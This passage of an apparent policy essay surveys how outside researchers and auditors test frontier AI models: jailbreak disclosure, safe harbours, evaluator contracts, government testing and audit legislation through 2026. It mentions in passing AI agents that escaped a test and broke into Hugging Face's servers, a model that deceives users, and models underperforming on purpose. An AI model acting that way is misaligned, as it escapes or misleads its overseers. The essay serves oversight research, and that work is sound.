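BSA's argument to the American inquiry is harder to answer. BSA said that companies will look less thoroughly if they have to publish what they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warned that a developer may also avoid documenting risks because the record could help someone prove negligence in a later lawsuit. But these concerns apply mainly to a company's own investigations. An outside tester has already found the fault, and keeping it secret does not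 make the tester more honest.

Secrecy also keeps warnings from other developers. An attack that works on one model often works on competing models, so a report that reaches only one company may leave a dozen others exposed.

### Testers without a contract

Most outside researchers have no agreement with the company they study. Raji and colleagues describe legal pressure on several who investigated social media and facial recognition. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it targeted advertisements. AlgorithmWatch, a German group, faced legal threats over its study of Instagram, and its researchers said Facebook, which owns Instagram, had shut the project down. Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had been monitoring it.

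Companies can base such threats on privacy, intellectual property or anti-hacking law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains how two American laws might apply to language models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets round a technical barrier that protects copyrighted work. It is unclear how far either law covers a person who merely types unusual prompts, but the risk worries researchers. When OpenAI sought to have a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

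Researchers are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued. A developer's terms of service typically forbid the outputs that safety testers try to provoke, and they let the company close an account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. One of those colleagues, the artist Reid Southen, found that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests. Each new account cost money, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

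According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers respond to the risks by delaying their work, picking less sensitive subjects, or sharing results only with friends. These observations come from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research, so they leave out anyone the risks had deterred altogether.

Many researchers turn to open models because they can run them on their own computers, without an account that a company could close. The licence can still impose conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended if somebody used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

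### Two promises to good-faith testers

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two voluntary promises. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour is a promise to make every reasonable effort not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to reinstate any the company suspends by mistake. A company that made only the first promise could still end a project by closing the tester's account.

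Both promises would cover everything the usage policy forbids. Earlier safe harbours mostly protected people looking for traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account, and left out people testing whether a chatbot would produce hate speech.

In return, researchers would have to report a flaw promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, and keep the flaw's details confidential for an agreed period. They would also have to withhold anything illegal to publish.

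In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, and they are right, because a promise of protection doesn't protect testers if the company can withdraw it whenever it dislikes their findings.

The obvious objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would get no protection. This works less well for accounts, since a developer watching dangerous requests arrive has to decide at once whether to block them. The paper offers two solutions:

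- **Approval in advance.** Universities or non-profits vet researchers and give them access that the developer can trace. The institution is responsible for any misuse.
- **Appeal afterwards.** The developer can suspend an account, but it must explain its decision and offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

A developer could offer both advance approval and appeals. Advance approval prevents interruptions, but it may favour well-connected researchers if developers choose only a few partner institutions. Appeals are open to everyone, but a suspended researcher loses time while waiting for an answer.

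Both promises bind only the company that makes them. A researcher who deliberately generates certain illegal images to test a safeguard may still be committing a crime, and no developer can waive that liability. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue similar guidance for AI testing, and to pass legislation where guidance is not enough.

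### One report for every affected company

In 2025 more than 30 researchers, again led by Longpre, extended the plan from protecting testers to handling what they find. Under their proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers would use a standard report form, companies would give them the legal and technical protection proposed in 2024, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass each report to the affected developers and track their responses.

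This follows the practice in computer security, where the CERT Coordination Center has done similar work since 1988. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and the centre contacts every affected company. The companies have a limited time to repair the flaw before the centre publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

Google doubts that disclosure deadlines suit jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about some jailbreaks, a strict deadline could give criminals a working method. But without a deadline, the company could keep the problem secret for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a sensible compromise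 in which researchers keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but may describe the problem in general terms once the developer has fixed it or the waiting period has ended.

The reporting form now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source website that prepares one report for all the affected developers, security bodies and incident databases. The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. When the site opened as a demonstration in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so researchers still had to send most reports themselves.

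### What developers accept

In one of the first changes, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought the limits remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI testing that other companies can adopt.

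In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the ways to report a jailbreak. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | What the outsider may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty programme for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for accepted applicants | Nothing without consent; the confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
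| Anthropic, weapons | A similar bounty programme | Nothing without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, hacking | An unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5, open to anyone | The findings, once the researcher and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No agreed procedure |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme for reporting security flaws | No agreed procedure |
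| SpaceXAI | An email address | No agreed procedure |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used SpaceXAI's address to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

The two Anthropic programmes show that a developer can choose much more open terms. People who report a hacking jailbreak sign no confidentiality agreement and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. It is unclear whether researchers may do that under the weapons bounties. This lack of clarity is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the other developers need the details to block the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. Anthropic set up the hacking programme after the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5.

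### What evaluators' contracts allow

Evaluators invited by a developer have little reason to fear a lawsuit or a closed account as long as they keep to their contract, but the contract may limit what they can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release. These organisations may use their work in research and academic publications only if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing.

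OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. But the published clauses do not limit the review to those two grounds or set a deadline for it. An evaluator with a critical report would have to rely on the company to follow its stated practice.

The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model, or version of a model, that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, along with whatever the evaluator discovered by using it. Suppose an evaluator tests an early version in March and finds that it deceives its users. OpenAI then retrains the model and releases a different version in May. The evaluator still needs permission to publish the finding, because the March version was never released. The same applies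 to versions without safety training, so OpenAI has more control over findings that come from deeper access.

One of the published clauses ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. After that delay, the findings would be more useful for historical research than for choosing a model.

OpenAI has since revised its terms. In September 2026 it published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before findings are published. If that time is limited, this resembles the restricted transparency that Raji and colleagues recommended. In November OpenAI announced agreements under which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for publication,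 disclosure periods and resolving disputes.

OpenAI gave Apollo Research the further right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. It does not require the developer to reveal trade secrets, and it helps readers interpret a short or favourable report. If Apollo finds no sign that a model resists control, for example, readers can learn whether Apollo had the chance to look in the right places. Every evaluator's contract should include this right, whatever else stays confidential.

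### Staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees tell them. This dependence became the subject of a public dispute after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

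Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, not in writing. Wang reported a different reason, concerning access to an executive's email, but also warned that employees who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. The three say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

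OpenAI rejects their account. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

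OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person's job involves working with an auditor. But whoever is right, a remaining employee who can't tell which conversation with METR broke the rules, if any did, has a reason to say less in the next one. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce that uncertainty and make later disputes easier to judge. OpenAI's November protocols include a part on discussions with employees.

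The three researchers said in their joint letter that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. METR was among the four organisations OpenAI announced in November, so the first fear had not come true. The second has more support, since NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the new programme far more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

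## Which proposals companies and governments adopted

OpenAI voluntarily signed its November agreements with evaluators, and nothing obliges it to renew them. Most outside testing of language models is also voluntary, so it matters whether a company or government has adopted a proposal as a promise, a practice or a duty. A promise is a public statement that outsiders will check a model, and a practice is checking that takes place. A duty exists only if somebody can penalise a developer that keeps evaluators out, fails to hire them or ignores their findings. By December 2026 developers had made many promises and outsiders were doing a fair amount of testing, but there were few duties.

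### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would arrange internal and external red-teaming of their models. Eight more made the same promise in September. All fifteen agreed to look for risks of misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security, and to reward outsiders who reported faults. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others already released. They did not specify who would choose the testers, how long the testers would have, or what a company would do about a bad result.

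The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023. Two months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Giving access was voluntary for the companies, as the American promise was, but the British arrangement probably changed more because it created a staff to request the access and use it.

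### What companies do

Developers now describe their outside testing in some detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the practices of the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers, and divides the work by its purpose. OpenAI published a similar list three months later:

| Purpose, in the Forum's terms | What the outsiders do | Closest form at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
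| Confirmation | Repeat the developer's tests, or check its methods and reasoning | Methodology review |
| Robustness | Apply their own methods, or attack the safeguards | Independent evaluation |
| Supplementation | Contribute expertise or staff that the developer lacks | Probing by subject experts |

Confirmation is the closest of these to an audit. An outsider might repeat a test on which the model fell just short of a dangerous ability, since a small error there could change the release decision. Repeating a test exactly is difficult because the outsider needs nearly the same model, the original prompts and the scoring rules, and a slight rewording may change the result. An outsider can also ask whether a test measures the right thing, for instance whether a hacking exercise tests the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic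 review, the outsider examines the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release.

OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model it released with open weights in 2025. People can retrain such a model to be dangerous, so OpenAI first did this itself to estimate the worst that could happen. Outside assessors spent several weeks reading the results and recommending improvements. OpenAI says it changed its final training process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Most of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed in 2022 had seen companies ignore their recommendations, so answering each one in writing is an improvement, and other developers could easily do the same.

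OpenAI had a fair reason for asking for a review, which was that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat the training. But the assessors were checking OpenAI's measurements without any of their own for comparison.

OpenAI divided the testing of GPT-5, a larger model also released in 2025, among several groups. METR measured its "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks it can complete. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, supplied a test of practical knowledge about viruses. Irregular assessed the model's hacking ability. A panel of experts worked through their own biological scenarios with a version that refuses no requests, and scored how much it would help a novice. Several organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which can show when a model is underperforming on purpose.

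This is much more than ARC Evals received for GPT-4, but all of it concerns the model. None of the outside assessors was there to judge how OpenAI makes decisions, and OpenAI weighed their evidence under its own release rules. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. Few of the people behind the 2022 and 2023 proposals would dispute that. They would object more to the Forum's view that developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessment goes, based on what the developers expect to be most useful. The Forum also admits that its members want different things from outside assessment, that few organisations can do the work, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare.

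### What the best outside reviews lack

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only the access available to any customer. Companies' published reports on their models sometimes omitted outside testers' methods, or even their names. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without letting the evaluators reassess it. Evaluators paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk.

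This last gap can make an accurate report misleading. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company that made it:

- The auditor examines the public product, while employees use an internal version with wider permissions and weaker controls.
- The developer later loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool, so the audited system no longer exists.
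- Each component is safe by itself, but the software that joins them lets the model carry out a harmful task in small steps.
- The public interface is secure but the stored weights are not, and a thief can run the model without any of its safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and its management, and to state how much confidence an audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

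| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The peak of existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader judgement of the company's risks, with more confidential evidence and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
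| AAL-3 | Greater confidence across the company's systems and procedures, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. This is a serious limit, because in Gujarat the reports that looked best were often false. An AAL-1 report is therefore not proof that a developer has told the truth.

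Brundage and colleagues name METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would commit sabotage as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. Three of the paper's listed authors work at METR, so the judgment is not independent, though AAL-1 is a low grade. Brundage and colleagues also mention the gpt-oss review and an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A competitor has the skills to test a model and no wish to be lenient, but it has other interests in the result, and both companies took part voluntarily.

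Governance audits, which Mökander and colleagues wanted to make compulsory, are the hardest part of their plan to find in practice. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in covers one incident, which is narrower than an audit of the whole company. Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, but the public can see only the certificate, not the auditor's findings. No frontier developer appears to have published a full governance audit by an outside body since Brundage and colleagues wrote. The work that evaluators began inside OpenAI in November may come closer to a full governance audit.

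### Government testing

The American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A few later collaborations also let government testers see a model's written reasoning and the developer's internal documents.

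Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' tests found safety problems before release and that the developers then dealt with them. This is some of the clearest evidence that outside testing before release can make a model safer, which was the main practical claim that Anderljung and colleagues made in 2023.

The agreements gave neither institute a veto. The British institute has described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe. A developer that disliked a finding could release the model anyway, and could submit its next model for testing later or not at all.

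The American government can nevertheless stop a model by other means, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The June order and the voluntary review framework that followed in August make the remark plausible. If it is right, American developers already wait for a kind of permission, but no statute specifies what they must show to get it or lets the public see why the government granted it.

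### Europe's duty and its exceptions

The European Union has come closest to a general duty to use outside evaluators. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but leaves open who does the work. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills this in. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own staff. The code allows two exceptions:

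- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as a comparable model already accepted as safe.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the developer itself judges whether a new model resembles an old one and has a reason to find that it does. The second is more worrying because few organisations can test a frontier model, so a half-hearted search for one could easily fail. A developer that offered poor access and a short deadline might attract no testers, and could then release the model based only on its own evidence.

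Signatories to the code also agree to give some outside researchers free access to a model after release and not to retaliate against those who test it in good faith. These commitments are close to the two safe harbours Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a developer that does not sign must still satisfy the AI Act in some other way, so the code carries more weight than the White House commitments did.

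The Act itself goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through an interface or to the source code, and can fine companies that refuse. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. The developer neither chooses the evaluator nor controls the result, which is what Raji and colleagues wanted. However, the Commission can order an evaluation only when it lacks information or suspects a serious risk, and most models can reach the market without one.

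### What survived in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in September 2025.

The surviving text requires a large developer to publish a description of how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved when it releases a new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

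*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without strong outside verification, the state will be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The first point is stronger, because officials who see only what a company publishes will usually learn of a broken commitment from a whistleblower or an accident.

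An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not. ARI preferred the RAISE Act to California's law because the RAISE Act required a company's safety protocols to be reasonable.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bills in Illinois and Michigan had included audits in 2025, but the three laws do not all require developers to hire an auditor. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among states and foreign governments on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such frameworks give auditors a standard to check a company against, which hardly existed in 2022, but they do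 not give auditors access to the company.

### The accord of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for compulsory, independent audits, citing that summer's incidents involving AI agents (ARI, 2026). One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might gain work if audits became compulsory, but most of the others, such as Consumer Reports, have no obvious commercial stake.

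Thirteen days later President Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed a voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board is to review what the internal and external auditors find (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The agreement says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

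This promise goes further than the one made in 2023, because an auditor who reports to the board on a company's controls does part of a governance audit, while red-teamers look for faults in a model. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors.

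In December the White House published the dates to which the companies had agreed, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

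The auditors will start a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are due. That could help if a company lets its auditor comment on a draft. But the company both writes the standards and hires the auditor, so it can write lenient standards and choose a lenient auditor. The first board meetings are due on the same day as the standards, so the directors are unlikely to have a finished audit by then. As Stan notes, the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

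Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if the White House insisted on accreditation, but the question is still a good one. Raji and colleagues wanted an oversight board to answer it, and the accord has nothing comparable.

### The bills in Congress

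Federal disclosure and auditing requirements were under discussion throughout 2026. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, would have put CAISI in charge of both. According to LawAI, a legal research group, one section would have imposed disclosure duties like those in California and New York, and another would have set up the audits that those states had left out. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, licensed verification organisations would have audited large developers twice a year. The draft would have applied roughly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trained models using more than 10^26 operations. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on the development of AI models.

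Much of the argument over the draft came from this trade. A state would have given up its own law in exchange for strict audits, which no state law then guaranteed, but Congress could have weakened those audits later.

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The act made little progress, and in mid-September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills, including one that would require outside audits, had reached the House floor.

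By December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
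| What the model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal or public use |
| Backing | Trahan; Obernolte is not formally on the new version | Senator Adam Schiff | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House, as a discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from current practice. Evaluators work inside OpenAI at the company's invitation, but this draft would have government officials do the evaluating and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. The officials would also test models before a company used them internally. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of the public product can miss models used internally. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow.

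Government evaluators would solve the problem of who chooses the auditor, but the government would have to hire them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. The delay would give CAISI time to recruit, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem because the technology changes so fast. Their concern is reasonable, since the best models of December 2026 will probably be obsolete by the time the measures take effect.

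An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would also set up a government programme to evaluate advanced AI. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, calls the bill a great first step but objects that developers would not have to tell the government about a model before training it or using it internally. The SAFE AI Act addresses the objection about internal use.

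None of these proposals is law, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The drafts do have a precedent in drug regulation. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States made approval of new medicines compulsory only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937.

### Borrowing and resemblance

Some measures that resemble the proposals of 2022 and 2023 came before them, so they did not result from them. The White House commitments came four months before Anderljung and colleagues published their call for outside scrutiny, and OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 through a controlled interface when Shevlane described structured access.

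Brundage and colleagues draw most clearly on the earlier proposals. They say they build on work that includes external scrutiny requirements for frontier language models and "layered approaches combining governance, model, and application audits", descriptions that match the plans of Anderljung and colleagues and of Mökander and colleagues. Anderljung, Bucknall, Trager and Casper are also listed as authors of the Brundage paper. But that paper is itself a proposal, so it doesn't show that any company or government adopted these ideas.

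Some of the ideas reached government through people who had helped propose them. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the European code. Two of his co-authors on the 2023 paper about extreme risks took senior technical posts at the new institutes, Jade Leung in Britain and Paul Christiano in the United States. These roles make it likely that the proposals had some influence, though the code had many other contributors and its rules on outside evaluators cannot be traced to one paper.

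The accord and the bills are connected to the earlier proposals only by resemblance. The accord's auditors would do some of what Mökander and colleagues asked of a governance auditor, and the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. The idea that developers should not choose their own auditors has been adopted least. It has legal force in the European Commission's reserve power, but in Washington it is still a discussion draft.
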